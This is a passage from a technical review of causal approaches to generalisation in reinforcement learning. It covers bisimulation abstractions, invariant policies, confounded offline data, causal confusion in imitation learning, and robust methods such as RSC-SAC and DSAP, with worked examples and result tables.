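Bisimulation provides a criterion for what the agent may drop. An equivalence relation between states is a bisimulation if any two equivalent states s₁ and s₂ satisfy two conditions for every action a:

1. They give the same expected reward: R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a).
2. They have the same probability of moving into each class G of equivalent states: P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a).

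The name "bisimulation" comes from the idea that two bisimilar processes can simulate each other, so everything an agent can do in one has a counterpart in the other (*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces this history). In Zhang and colleagues' example of a dishwashing robot, two views of the kitchen are equivalent if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, whatever the wallpaper looks like.

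In CartPole, grouping states by position and angle satisfies the first condition but not the second, because states in the same group can have different velocities and so move to different groups. Grouping them by the two velocities as well satisfies both conditions. An optimal policy for the reduced process then gives an optimal policy for the original one. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) calls this a critical motivation for using bisimulations.

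*Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes bisimulation as the strictest kind of state abstraction based on dynamics. Bisimulation can treat two states as different even when the same action is best in both. Researchers often relax it to a bisimulation metric, a distance that is small when two states have similar rewards and lead to similar next states.

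### The ancestors of the reward

Zhang and colleagues prove that the variables the reward function uses, together with all their ancestors in the causal graph of the transitions, form a sufficient description in every environment of the family. Treating two observations as equivalent whenever they agree on these variables gives a bisimulation. The theorem assumes that variables at one step affect only that step's reward and the next step's variables, and that the next values of different variables are independent given the present observation.

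S satisfies the first condition because it includes everything the reward depends on. It satisfies the second because it also includes the parents of each of its members, so the next values of S depend only on its present values and the action. The environments differ only through interventions on variables outside S, so the rewards and transition probabilities are the same in all of them.

The last step requires a restriction that Zhang and colleagues state only in their appendix. Their main text allows an environment to intervene on any single variable in the observation, but the appendix excludes the reward's ancestors, because changing how they evolve would change the hidden dynamics. The theorem therefore shows what the agent can discard, but only for new environments that don't change anything that affects the reward.

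### Tracing the ancestors from data

If the relations are linear and the variables are given, Zhang and colleagues find S by applying ICP repeatedly:

1. Start a list of targets with the reward as its only entry.
2. Take a target from the list and use ICP, on data labelled by environment, to find its direct causes.
3. Add these causes to S, and put any new ones on the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

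In CartPole, the first round should find the position and angle, and later rounds should find the velocities. Wall colour is never added to the list because nothing on the list depends on it. Each round uses the level α/n, where n is the number of variables, to keep the overall error level at α. Every round tests every subset, so 20 variables may need 21 rounds of about a million tests each.

ICP guards against false causes but may miss true ones. Missing a cause is more harmful here, because a missing ancestor violates the bisimulation conditions even in the training environments, and the procedure then never searches for that ancestor's own causes. A spurious variable in the state description does harm only if the agent comes to rely on it.

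The theorem and the algorithm also have conflicting requirements for the training environments. ICP relies on changes in the causes of its target. If the environments alter only variables outside S, and the agent starts and explores the same way in each without reacting to those variables, the reward has the same distribution everywhere. The empty set then passes the test, and ICP returns no variables. Zhang and colleagues note that if the environments do alter the reward's ancestors, ICP still finds the right variables, but these no longer form a valid abstraction over all the environments together. One solution is to vary the starting states or the exploration policy, which changes how often the agent visits each state without changing any transition.

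Too little variation across the training environments can also make a false description look correct. Zhang and colleagues consider a variable that stays constant throughout training. Adding it to S violates neither condition in those environments, but can violate the second in a new environment where the variable changes.

### Learning the description from images

For images and non-linear dynamics, Zhang and colleagues replace the search over subsets with neural networks:

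- A shared encoder φ turns an observation into features z, which should contain only the state. A separate encoder for each environment produces features η for everything else.
- A shared dynamics model predicts the next z from the present z and the action, and each environment has its own model for η.
- A decoder reconstructs the next observation from the predicted z and η, while a reward model uses only z and the action.
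- A classifier tries to tell from z which environment the observation came from.

The training objective is

J = J_D + α_R · J_R − α_C · H,

where J_D is the squared error of the reconstructed observation, J_R is the squared error of the predicted reward, and H is the entropy of the classifier's guesses, which is highest when the classifier has no idea which environment it is dealing with. The weights α_R and α_C are settings. The classifier learns to identify the environment while the encoder learns to defeat it, which makes the training adversarial.

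Defeating the classifier requires z to have the same distribution in every environment, whereas finding an invariant relation, as in ICP, requires the target to have the same distribution given the chosen variables. If the cart starts on the left in one room and on the right in the other, its position can help the classifier identify the room, so the objective favours an encoder that blurs the position. Varying the starting states would therefore help the linear algorithm but hinder this one.

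The decoder must also reproduce the background, which the agent does not need. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) avoids this by training an encoder so that distances between features match a bisimulation metric. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) added such an encoder to a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions so that an agent can plan.

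### From model error to value error

Zhang and colleagues also bound the effect of an imperfect description on the estimated return. Let Q(x, a) be the expected return from taking action a at observation x and then following a given policy, and let Q̄(φ(x), a) be the same quantity in the learnt model. Then

|Q(x, a) − Q̄(φ(x), a)| ≤ (ε_R + γ·L·ε_D) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, ε_D is the largest distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next features, and L limits how fast the policy's value can change as the features change. With γ = 0.99, L = 10 and both errors equal to 0.01, the bound is 10.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so small errors at each step can add up to a noticeable error in value.

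Both errors are maxima over all observations, including those in environments the agent has never visited. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bound should improve with the total number of samples rather than the number of environments, which would help because environments are scarce. But even a million frames from two environments do not limit the largest error in a third. A second theorem bounds the transition model's average error in a new environment using the distance between the two distributions of features. Zhang and colleagues concede that its requirements are difficult to guarantee in practice.

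### What Zhang and colleagues tested

In the linear experiment, x₁ and x₂ each equal their own previous value plus noise, and a third variable, x₃, equals the previous value of x₂ plus noise. Zhang and colleagues trained in three environments with different noise distributions, and the algorithm kept x₁ and x₂. They tested two linear predictors in environments that set x₃ to new values. The predictor that used only x₁ and x₂ had no generalisation error, but the error of the one that used all three variables could grow without limit. x₃ adds no information once x₂ is known, so its weight in the second predictor can come only from sampling error. Even a weight of 0.001 gives an error of 1 when x₃ is 1,000. The training environments changed the noise in all three variables, including x₁ and x₂, which belong in the description. This gave ICP the variation it requires but violated the appendix's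 restriction.

The next two experiments used Cheetah Run, a simulated running robot, with ten random seeds each. In the first, the networks learnt to predict the robot's motion against two background colours and were then tested on two new ones. Zhang and colleagues' method had a lower error than either a single model trained on the pooled data or the same method trained on one background. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and they found it very hard to tune. In the second experiment, the networks learnt to imitate an expert from images taken at two camera angles and were tested on a third. The error in predicting the expert's actions grew during training for every method, but it grew more slowly for Zhang and colleagues' method.

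Only the last experiment trained an RL agent with the learnt description. The agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, using numerical state variables instead of images. Zhang and colleagues added a spurious variable equal to the last state variable times a factor, which was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. They also added an environment label, and noise on the original variable to make the agent more likely to rely on the noise-free copy. An agent that read the copy in the test as if the factor were still 2 would overestimate the true value by half. Over ten seeds, the method had a much smaller generalisation gap than ordinary training on both environments or training with IRM. However, Kirk and colleagues warned that a gap can also be small because the agent does badly in training.

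A new background colour, another camera angle and one rescaled variable are all small shifts. The tests show that the method can remove a nuisance variable that differs between two training environments, but they are weak evidence about cases with many such variables. Other tests leave out the search for spurious features. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their CausalPPO algorithm closes 99.8–100% of the gap on three CartPole variants, but it ignores spurious features "by construction". The result confirms that an agent does well without these features once somebody has identified them.

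### Invariant policies

An agent may be able to benefit from invariance without a model of the dynamics. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies the idea behind IRM directly to actions. Its method, IPO, searches for features Φ and a rule π from features to actions that maximise the total return over the training environments, subject to π being the best rule for those features in each environment separately.

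Sonar and colleagues train the invariant policy as a game. Each environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of all of them. Training updates the policies in turn, each to raise the average policy's return in its own environment. Under mild conditions, the points where no policy can raise that return by changing alone are exactly the invariant policies. They found little benefit in learning Φ, so in most tests they passed the observation through unchanged.

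The table compares this version of IPO with ordinary training on the pooled environments. In the linear control task, the state has 20 dimensions, and the observation includes 1,000 distracting dimensions that change between environments. In the key task, an agent in a small grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Training uses red and green keys, and the test uses grey ones. In the door task, a robot with a hook opens doors whose hinge friction is 0 or 0.1 in training.

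| Test | Ordinary training | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Linear control, 2 training environments (cost, lower is better) | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 78.8 ± 3.5 |
| Linear control, 10 training environments (cost) | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
| Grey keys (reward) | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| Doors with friction 1.1 (success) | 96.6% ± 2.1 | 99.0% ± 1.3 |
| Doors with friction 1.5 (success) | 78.2% ± 13.7 | 81.0% ± 12.6 |

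IPO's advantage is clear in linear control, but it depends on the number of distractors. With 100 distractors and five training environments, IPO had a cost of 42.5 and a plain two-layer linear policy had a cost of 36.3, while a controller that saw the full state would have a cost of 32.1. The differences in the key and door tasks are small compared with the variation between random seeds. However, the door robot learnt to hook the handle, which also works on stiff doors, in all five runs with IPO. With ordinary training, it hooked the handle in only one run, pushed with the outside of the hook in three and mixed the two in the fifth.

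The invariance constraint probably does not explain these results. In the key task, both methods scored 0.94 with red keys and with green keys, so their policies were about equally close to optimal in each training environment. The constraint therefore does not distinguish between them, and IPO's better result with grey keys must come from how its game-like training proceeds. IPO also used half the learning rate of ordinary training in all three tasks, which could account for part of the difference. Sonar and colleagues prove no guarantee for new environments and leave this to future work.

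### When an invariant policy is the safest choice

Such a guarantee exists for contextual bandits, which are single-step decision problems. The agent sees some variables X, chooses an action and receives a reward that may also depend on hidden variables U. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the distributions of X and U can change in any way between environments, but that the mechanism producing the reward stays fixed. It judges a policy by its expected reward in the worst environment.

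In a simplified version of their example, U is a patient's hidden genetic factor, and the reward is U under drug 0 and −U under drug 1, plus noise. The doctor sees a measurement X₁ = γU + noise, where γ depends on the hospital. U and both noise terms are standard normal. In a hospital with γ = 1, the best policy is to give drug 0 when X₁ is positive and drug 1 otherwise, which earns 0.56 on average. In a hospital with γ = −1, the same policy earns −0.56. A policy that ignores X₁ earns 0 in both. (U confounds the measurement and the reward here, not the action and the reward.)

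This failure requires hidden variables. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that an agent that observes every relevant variable can pool the data from all environments and optimise as usual, and the result is optimal in the worst case. They assume that every combination of values of X can occur in every environment. That assumption helps explain why nuisance variables such as wall colour do harm in block MDPs, even though each observation reveals the state. An agent that has seen only red and blue walls has no data on green ones, so the assumption fails.

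With hidden variables, the guarantee concerns policies that use only an invariant set of variables, meaning a set for which the reward has the same distribution in every environment, given those variables, when the policy uses nothing else. Among these policies, the one with the highest average reward in training is worst-case optimal among all policies if three conditions hold:

- At least one invariant set exists.
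- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly.
- For every environment there is another with the same distribution of X, in which the unstable variables carry no information about U.

The third condition ensures that relying on an unstable variable cannot improve worst-case performance. Without the last two conditions, the guarantee is only that the chosen policy does at least as well in every environment as always taking the same action.

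Finding invariant sets is harder than in supervised prediction because the policy that collected the data can hide them. If doctors used X₁ to choose drugs, a change in γ also changes who gets which drug, and a set without X₁ may look unstable for that reason alone. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore resample the records, giving more weight to choices that a policy that doesn't use X₁ would have made, and test invariance on the new sample. They must also assume that a relation stable in the observed environments is stable in all of them.

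They tried the method on records of 5,700 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin, dividing 21 research groups into four environments that roughly correspond to continents. When they trained on three environments and tested on the fourth, the invariant policy did about as well as policies that ignored invariance. The search for causes of the reward found none. They then created the kind of shift the method is designed for by hiding two genetic factors and adding an artificial variable whose relation to those factors differed between environments. The invariant policy now did better than the others in most test environments, though in one of the four it failed to exclude the artificial variable.

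### Where the approach breaks down

The block assumption fails when an observation does not reveal the state. Suppose that a camera in a second room films the cart from the other side of the rail, so that left and right change places. The same film then shows a cart to the left of the mark in one room and to the right in the other, and no function of the observation can give the correct push in both. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average error in estimated value is at least

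δ · (H − 1) / log₂ N,

where N is the number of distinct values that states can have, δ is the smallest difference between two of them, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the value, in bits, after the agent has seen the observation. With four equally likely values and an uninformative observation, the error is at least δ/2. With only two values the bound is never positive, so it does not cover the simplest cases. Memory can help, since one trial push shows which way the picture moves, and Sonar and colleagues note that their framework can include policies with memory.

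When one of the reward's causes changes, keeping the correct variables is not enough. On a sanded rail, an agent that keeps position and velocity still predicts the wrong motion. Adding friction to the state would restore a single set of dynamics for all rooms, but friction is not visible in the film, so the block assumption would fail. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (2020) extends the block MDP to families of tasks that differ in such a hidden parameter. Some policies, like the hooking robot's, tolerate these changes without the extension, but the reward-ancestor theorem cannot be used to predict which ones will.

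Restricting the agent to stable relations can also discard useful information. Other variables add nothing if the agent observes the reward's ancestors exactly, but if its readings are noisy, an effect of an ancestor can improve its estimate of that ancestor. In the pole experiment, the spurious variable was a clean copy of a noisy one, and an agent that knew the factor would do better by using the copy.

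In the drug example, this can lower the reward. Suppose that γ varies between hospitals but always lies between 0.5 and 2. The test rejects X₁ because its relation to the reward changes, and the invariant policy still earns 0. The policy that uses X₁ earns between 0.36 and 0.71, so it does better in every hospital. The guarantee does not apply because the third condition requires a hospital with γ = 0. Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge that using unstable information can help in all environments when the shifts are not too strong. Their method treats invariance as a yes-or-no property, and they suggest adapting methods from supervised prediction that trade some invariance for accuracy.

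## Correcting for hidden common causes

An agent that learns from data on someone else's decisions may get the effects of its own actions wrong, even if it keeps exactly the right variables. In the clinic's records, for example, the worse treatment looked better.

### When seeing and doing coincide

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, work out when an agent has to worry about this. If the evidence x includes every direct cause of the action, then for any later outcome y,

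P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, do(a)).

An agent that chooses its own actions meets this condition, because it has access to everything its choices depended on. It can average the rewards that followed an action in a given situation and treat the result as the action's effect. But the data it learns from has to include everything the policy used. If the policy acts on the last minute of video and the agent learns from single frames, some causes of its actions are missing from the data.

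In one example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. The shot goes in if the goalkeeper is also unfit. Each condition has probability 1/2. A coach who cannot tell which players are healthy sees half of all shots go in. If the coach then orders everyone near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots go in, because half of these players are injured. A player who knows that she is healthy and close to the goal expects a 1/2 chance of scoring whether she chooses to shoot or is ordered to.

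Recorded data can also be safe. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned from games by human masters, and Schulte and Poupart point out that everyone can see the whole board. Hidden common causes become a problem when the people or programs that made the decisions saw something relevant that the learner does not.

When a hidden cause affects the reward but not the agent's choice, the agent can still learn correct average effects from its own experience. However, it cannot adapt to that cause, and causal correction does not restore the missing information. Lacking that information can greatly reduce performance. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, reached less than half its usual performance when it could observe only part of the state.

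### A log that misleads

Suppose that a hidden cause U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward simply equals U. The action has no effect. The policy that produced the log could see U, and chose action 1 with probability 0.9 when U = 1 and 0.1 when U = 0. A log of 1,000 decisions would then contain, on average:

| | U = 1 (reward 1) | U = 0 (reward 0) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 450 | 50 | 0.9 |
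| Action 0 | 50 | 450 | 0.1 |

A learner without the U column would estimate that action 1 yields 0.8 more reward than action 0. Always taking action 1 would actually yield an average reward of 0.5, the same as any other policy. A larger log would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise without correcting its bias.

So far the mistake does no harm, because both actions are equally good. But if action 1 also lowers the reward by 0.3, the values estimated from the log are 0.6 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 0, while the true values are 0.2 and 0.5. The learner then picks the worse action, as it would for any reduction between 0 and 0.8.

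The relation between action and reward in this log is spurious, since it does not hold under any policy that cannot see U. Comparison with a second log could expose the problem. If another decision-maker had chosen action 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean reward after action 1 would be 0.6 in that log, but the distribution of the reward given both the action and U would be the same in both logs.

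### Back-door adjustment

If somebody recorded U, the remedy is simple. A back-door path is any path in the causal graph between the action and the reward that begins with an arrow into the action. Here there is one, action ← U → reward. Holding a variable on a path fixed blocks the path, except at a variable where two arrows meet head to head, where holding it fixed has the opposite effect. If a set of variables Z blocks every back-door path and contains no effects of the action, then

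P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(r | a, z) · P(z).

The expected reward for action 1 is 1 · 0.5 + 0 · 0.5 = 0.5, and for action 0 it is also 0.5. The log's mean was 0.9 because it weighted the two values of U by 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 each.

The formula requires data on every combination of a and z. If the logged policy had chosen action 1 exactly when U = 1, the log would contain no examples of action 1 when U = 0, and no reweighting could make up for the missing data.

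### When nobody recorded the cause

An instrument is a variable that affects the action, shares no cause with the reward, and affects the reward only through the action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses airline tickets as an example. Ticket prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner may infer that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change the price but not people's wish to travel.

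In the log above, suppose a menu lists action 1 first on a random half of the days, which raises its share from 45% to 55%. The mean reward is 0.5 on both kinds of day. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in share gives an effect of 0/0.10 = 0, which is correct. If action 1 instead lowers the reward by 0.3, the ratio is −0.03/0.10 = −0.3, again correct. This ratio gives the average effect if the action has the same effect in every case. It is sensitive to noise when the instrument is weak. Here, an error of 0.01 in the difference in reward becomes an error of 0.1 in the effect.

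A proxy is a noisy reading of the hidden cause. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built three single-step decision tasks. One is modelled on a physician who doses patients according to a sensitivity that the records omit. The learner receives a proxy for the hidden value, which lies between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Adjusting for this proxy as if it were the hidden cause kept the reward high under strong confounding, while the standard policy got worse.

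That noise is small, however, and adjusting for a poorer proxy removes only part of the bias. If a proxy agrees with U 90% of the time in our log, the adjusted values are 0.74 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0. The false difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.49, and with 99% agreement it would still be 0.08.

Two proxies can remove the bias entirely. Let W and Z be separate readings of U, each correct 90% of the time. If h(1) = 1.125 and h(0) = −0.125, then h(W) has mean 1 when U = 1 and mean 0 when U = 0, so it can replace the reward, and its mean over the whole log is 0.5. The learner can find h without seeing U by requiring that h(W) and the reward have the same mean for every combination of Z and action. Statisticians call h a bridge function. The method requires that the action does not affect W, that Z does not affect the reward, and that both readings carry enough information about U.

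Without an instrument or proxies, we can still use the log to bound each action's value. Half of the cases had action 1, with a mean reward of 0.9. If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean reward in the other half under action 1 could have been anything in that range. The value of action 1 therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95, and the value of action 0 lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The intervals overlap, so we cannot determine from these data which action is better.

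### Causal confusion in imitation

In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's decisions instead of from rewards. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a failure in which giving the network more information makes the agent perform worse.

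In one example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, while a network trained on images of the road alone learns to brake for pedestrians. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well.

The error is easy to miss. Suppose the expert alternates between 50 frames of braking and 50 frames of driving, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame after each change, so it matches the expert in 98% of frames. When the car drives itself by this rule, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes and the light never comes on.

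The previous scene is a common cause of the light and the present braking. A pedestrian who was there a moment ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light, and that pedestrian is probably still there now. Conditioning on the present scene, which the network can see, blocks this path. With enough data on every combination of pedestrian and light, the network would learn that the light adds nothing to its prediction of braking. But a pedestrian appears with the light off in only one frame out of a hundred, so even though the network observes all the relevant variables, the demonstrations barely distinguish braking for a pedestrian from braking when the light is on.

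De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. In one version, the observation included the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the control tasks and as a symbol on the screen in the Atari games. In the other, random noise replaced the number, and the screen had no symbol. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the network given the symbol predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

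They also cite earlier driving results from the video game GTA V. A network that saw the car's past path predicted the expert's behaviour better than one that did not. But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied a lot.

Their remedy treats each of the n observed variables as either a cause of the expert's action or not, which gives 2ⁿ candidate graphs:

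1. Train a single network on all the graphs. For each training example, draw a random mask that hides some variables, and give the network the mask as well as what remains.
2. Choose masks and test them, either by letting the agent act with a mask and recording its return, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the masks lead to different actions.
3. Fit a linear regression of the scores on the masks, so that each variable gets a weight, and test promising masks more often. At the end, keep the best one.

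Acting in the environment worked better than asking the expert. On MountainCar and Hopper, the agent found the true causes after tens of episodes and earned almost as much reward as an agent without the misleading variable. GAIL, an imitation method that also practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 features. Acting in the environment then closed the reward gap on Pong and UpNDown and narrowed it on Enduro, while asking the expert did not help on these games.

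The more successful version is no longer pure imitation, because it uses rewards to search for the best mask by trial and error. The causal assumption shortens this search by leaving only n weights to learn. The variables also have to be separate. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's variables by randomly rotating the observations, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for the version that uses rewards, and from −140 to −165 for the version that queries the expert.

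Later methods avoid some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the case in which the misleading variable is the expert's previous action. Because this variable is known in advance, the agent can train without interacting with the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues change the starting state to find out which variables to mask. Their method needs no expert queries, rewards or given causal graph. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never masks a variable that influences the expert, and they apply it to CartPole and a simulated arm.

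Masking cannot help an imitator that sees less than the expert did. Schulte and Poupart describe an agent that learns to drive from drone footage, which shows the cars' positions but not their tail lights. The human drivers braked when they saw a tail light, and no subset of the recorded variables is enough to reproduce that rule. Shao studies cases like this, where the expert knew some of the hidden variables, and trains a policy on each episode's history, which may contain traces of those variables.

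### State-confounded decision processes

Hidden causes can also mislead an agent that learns from its own experience. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a car that meets heavy traffic in daylight and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on human activity and the time of day, which the agent does not observe, but brightness does not cause traffic. On the night of a big event, the car meets heavy traffic in the dark for the first time.

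They call their model a state-confounded MDP, in which a hidden variable c affects several parts of the next state at each step but does not directly affect the reward. The agent still chooses its actions based on the state it sees, so what it learns about their effects in training is not biased in the way the log was. However, the distribution of c may change and produce combinations of state features the agent has never seen. The agent should therefore maximise its return under the worst distribution of c within some distance of the training distribution.

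Standard robust RL instead allows any small change in the transition probabilities. Ding and colleagues prove that this can perform much worse. In some processes with T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard robust policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 lower when the distribution of c can change a lot, whatever size of change the policy was trained for.

Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, never estimates c. It takes a recorded state, picks one variable i, and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state. The replacement comes from the state with the largest ratio

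(difference in variable i)² / (sum of squared differences in the other variables).

For example, the current state might have brightness 1.0 and traffic 0.8. For a candidate with brightness 0.2 and traffic 0.5, the ratio of the squared difference in brightness to the squared difference in traffic is 0.64/0.09 ≈ 7.1. For another with brightness 0.1 and traffic 0.1, it is 0.81/0.49 ≈ 1.7. The algorithm takes the brightness from the first candidate, which has the higher ratio, and keeps the current traffic, producing a dark road with traffic of 0.8. A learnt dynamics model with a sparse causal graph then predicts the next state and reward, and SAC trains on a mixture of real and invented data.

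Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot tasks in which a correlation seen in training no longer holds at test time. The table gives rewards relative to ordinary SAC in the training environment.

| Task | SAC, shifted | Best of six other methods, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, training environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
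| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC scored highest on every shifted task by a wide margin and gave up little performance in training. But some of its competitors were weak even without a shift. The bisimulation method scored only 0.27 on Lift in the training environment and 0.12 after the shift, and it scored 0.01 on Door in both, so these results provide little evidence of how well bisimulation handles a shift.

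Sparsity alone does not explain the gains. A penalty on the number of inputs helped SAC when the correlation involved something irrelevant to the task, but not when both variables mattered, as with the positions of a door and its handle. On Behavior, RSC-SAC's score fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the swapping rule, to 0.51 without the causal graph, and to 0.41 without the dynamics model.

The tests suit the method, because swapping one variable between states produces the kind of combination that was missing from training. Swapping would do harm where the correlation is causal. For example, if a handle is attached to a door, a state that combines the handle from one door with the frame of another may be impossible. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swapping sometimes breaks true relations, and when they altered more than 80% of the data, performance fell in both training and testing. They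 tested only low-dimensional states, not images.

### Does a learnt graph remove confounding in DSAP?

In goal-conditioned RL, the agent receives a goal along with the state and earns a reward for reaching it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *DSAP* (2026) that a hidden variable z, such as the shape of an object, affects both the state s and the goal g, creating the path s ← z → g → a, where a is the action. To correct for this confounding, they propose using a causal graph G of the environment's dynamics, which they treat as a stand-in for z.

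The agent learns G from recorded transitions, with a penalty that favours few arrows. An abstraction network turns the state and the graph into a shorter description s̄, and the policy chooses

a = π(s̄, G, g).

To imitate the sum in the back-door formula, DSAP averages over several sampled graphs.

The causal argument fails. The policy receives g directly, and g lies on the path s ← z → g → a, so holding g fixed blocks the path with or without a graph. If we do not hold g fixed, holding G fixed instead does not block the path, because G is not on it. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by using s̄. Holding G fixed does block s̄ ← G ← g → a, but s̄ is also computed from s, so the path s̄ ← s ← z → g → a, which does not include G, stays open.

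One of the proposed formulas averages over goals. This would remove the dependence on g, but the policy needs that dependence to pursue the goal it is given. If half the goals require a push to the left and half a push to the right, the average action is no push. The correction is meant for the effect of the state on the action, which doesn't need to be estimated from confounded data because the designer already has the policy, the mechanism that produces the action.

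Two further details count against treating G as a stand-in for z. The formula for learning G uses states and actions but no goals, so the goal can affect the graph only through the data the agent collects. The theorem that guarantees a unique graph also assumes that all state variables are always observable.

DSAP still performed well. In Chemistry, the agent changes the colour of one node at a time to match a target, and a hidden graph determines how colours spread between five of the seven nodes. Wang and colleagues report that DSAP beat every other method, and by a wider margin when the test changed the colours. It recovered between 99.3% and 100% of the graph, though the two other graph-learning methods also reached at least 97.7%.

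The robot tests replaced a cube with a ball (Lift), increased the table's friction (Wipe), or changed the blocks' shape and colour with an immovable black block present (Stack). The table shows success rates over ten random seeds. GRADER also learns a causal graph, while ICIN receives the true one.

| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAP | 94.6% ± 8.6 | 96.9% ± 9.3 | 89.9% ± 11.3 |
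| GRADER | 88.9% ± 13.2 | 81.6% ± 9.1 | 86.9% ± 8.8 |
| ICIN | 90.1% ± 7.4 | 78.4% ± 13.5 | 61.5% ± 13.0 |
| SAC | 23.8% ± 11.4 | 21.5% ± 12.3 | 25.7% ± 12.6 |
| DSAP with a false graph | 77.4% ± 9.5 | 75.6% ± 11.2 | 81.3% ± 4.6 |
| DSAP without state abstraction | 69.6% ± 11.3 | 71.8% ± 11.2 | 58.3% ± 13.6 |

Wipe is the only task on which DSAP's lead over the next best method is large compared with the variation between seeds. Wipe changes the friction, which is a shift in dynamics and is unrelated to a common cause of state and goal.

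More likely, the graph helps the agent ignore what does not matter. A variable with no arrows, such as the immovable block, drops out of the description, much as it would under Zhang and colleagues' theorem on the reward's ancestors. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for DSAP. The last two rows of the table partly support this explanation. Removing the abstraction lowered success by 25 to 32 percentage points. With a false graph, DSAP still did better than with no abstraction, and on Stack it kept 23 points of the 32-point advantage. So some of the benefit comes from the abstraction network itself, and the rest from having the right graph. A test of the confounding argument would change how often each goal occurs with each state while keeping the objects and physics the same.

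### Confounded data and a changed environment

In a task with many steps, a hidden cause can distort both the rewards and the transitions in a log. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a confounded MDP. A hidden variable U is drawn at each step. The demonstrator chooses an action based on the state and U, and U also influences the reward and the next state.

An agent that can practise after studying such a log can use the log only for hints and rely on its own experience to find the best policy. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) both turn the log into extra rewards that guide the agent's early exploration. The standard bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a guess at how promising each state is. These bonuses largely cancel out over an episode, so a bad guess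 can slow learning but does not change which policy is best.

If practice is impossible and the new environment also differs from the old ones, the agent has two corrections to make. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine logs from two environments, neither of which would be enough alone. They use an additional recorded variable w that influences the next state but depends on neither the action nor the hidden cause, given the present state. Then

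P*(s′ | s, do(a)) = ∫ P₁(s′ | s, w, do(a)) · P₂(w | s) dw,

where the star marks the new environment. The first environment has to share the new one's mechanism for s′, and the second its mechanism for w.

For the cart, w could be whether the rail is wet. Suppose the first log comes from a laboratory with the same cart and rail as the new environment, where the rail is wet 10% of the time. After correction for hidden causes, a certain push brings the cart to the mark with probability 0.9 on a dry rail and 0.4 on a wet one, so it succeeds in the laboratory with probability 0.85. The second log comes from a different cart at a site with the same weather as the new environment, where the rail is wet 60% of the time. The push should therefore succeed in the new environment with probability 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.60.

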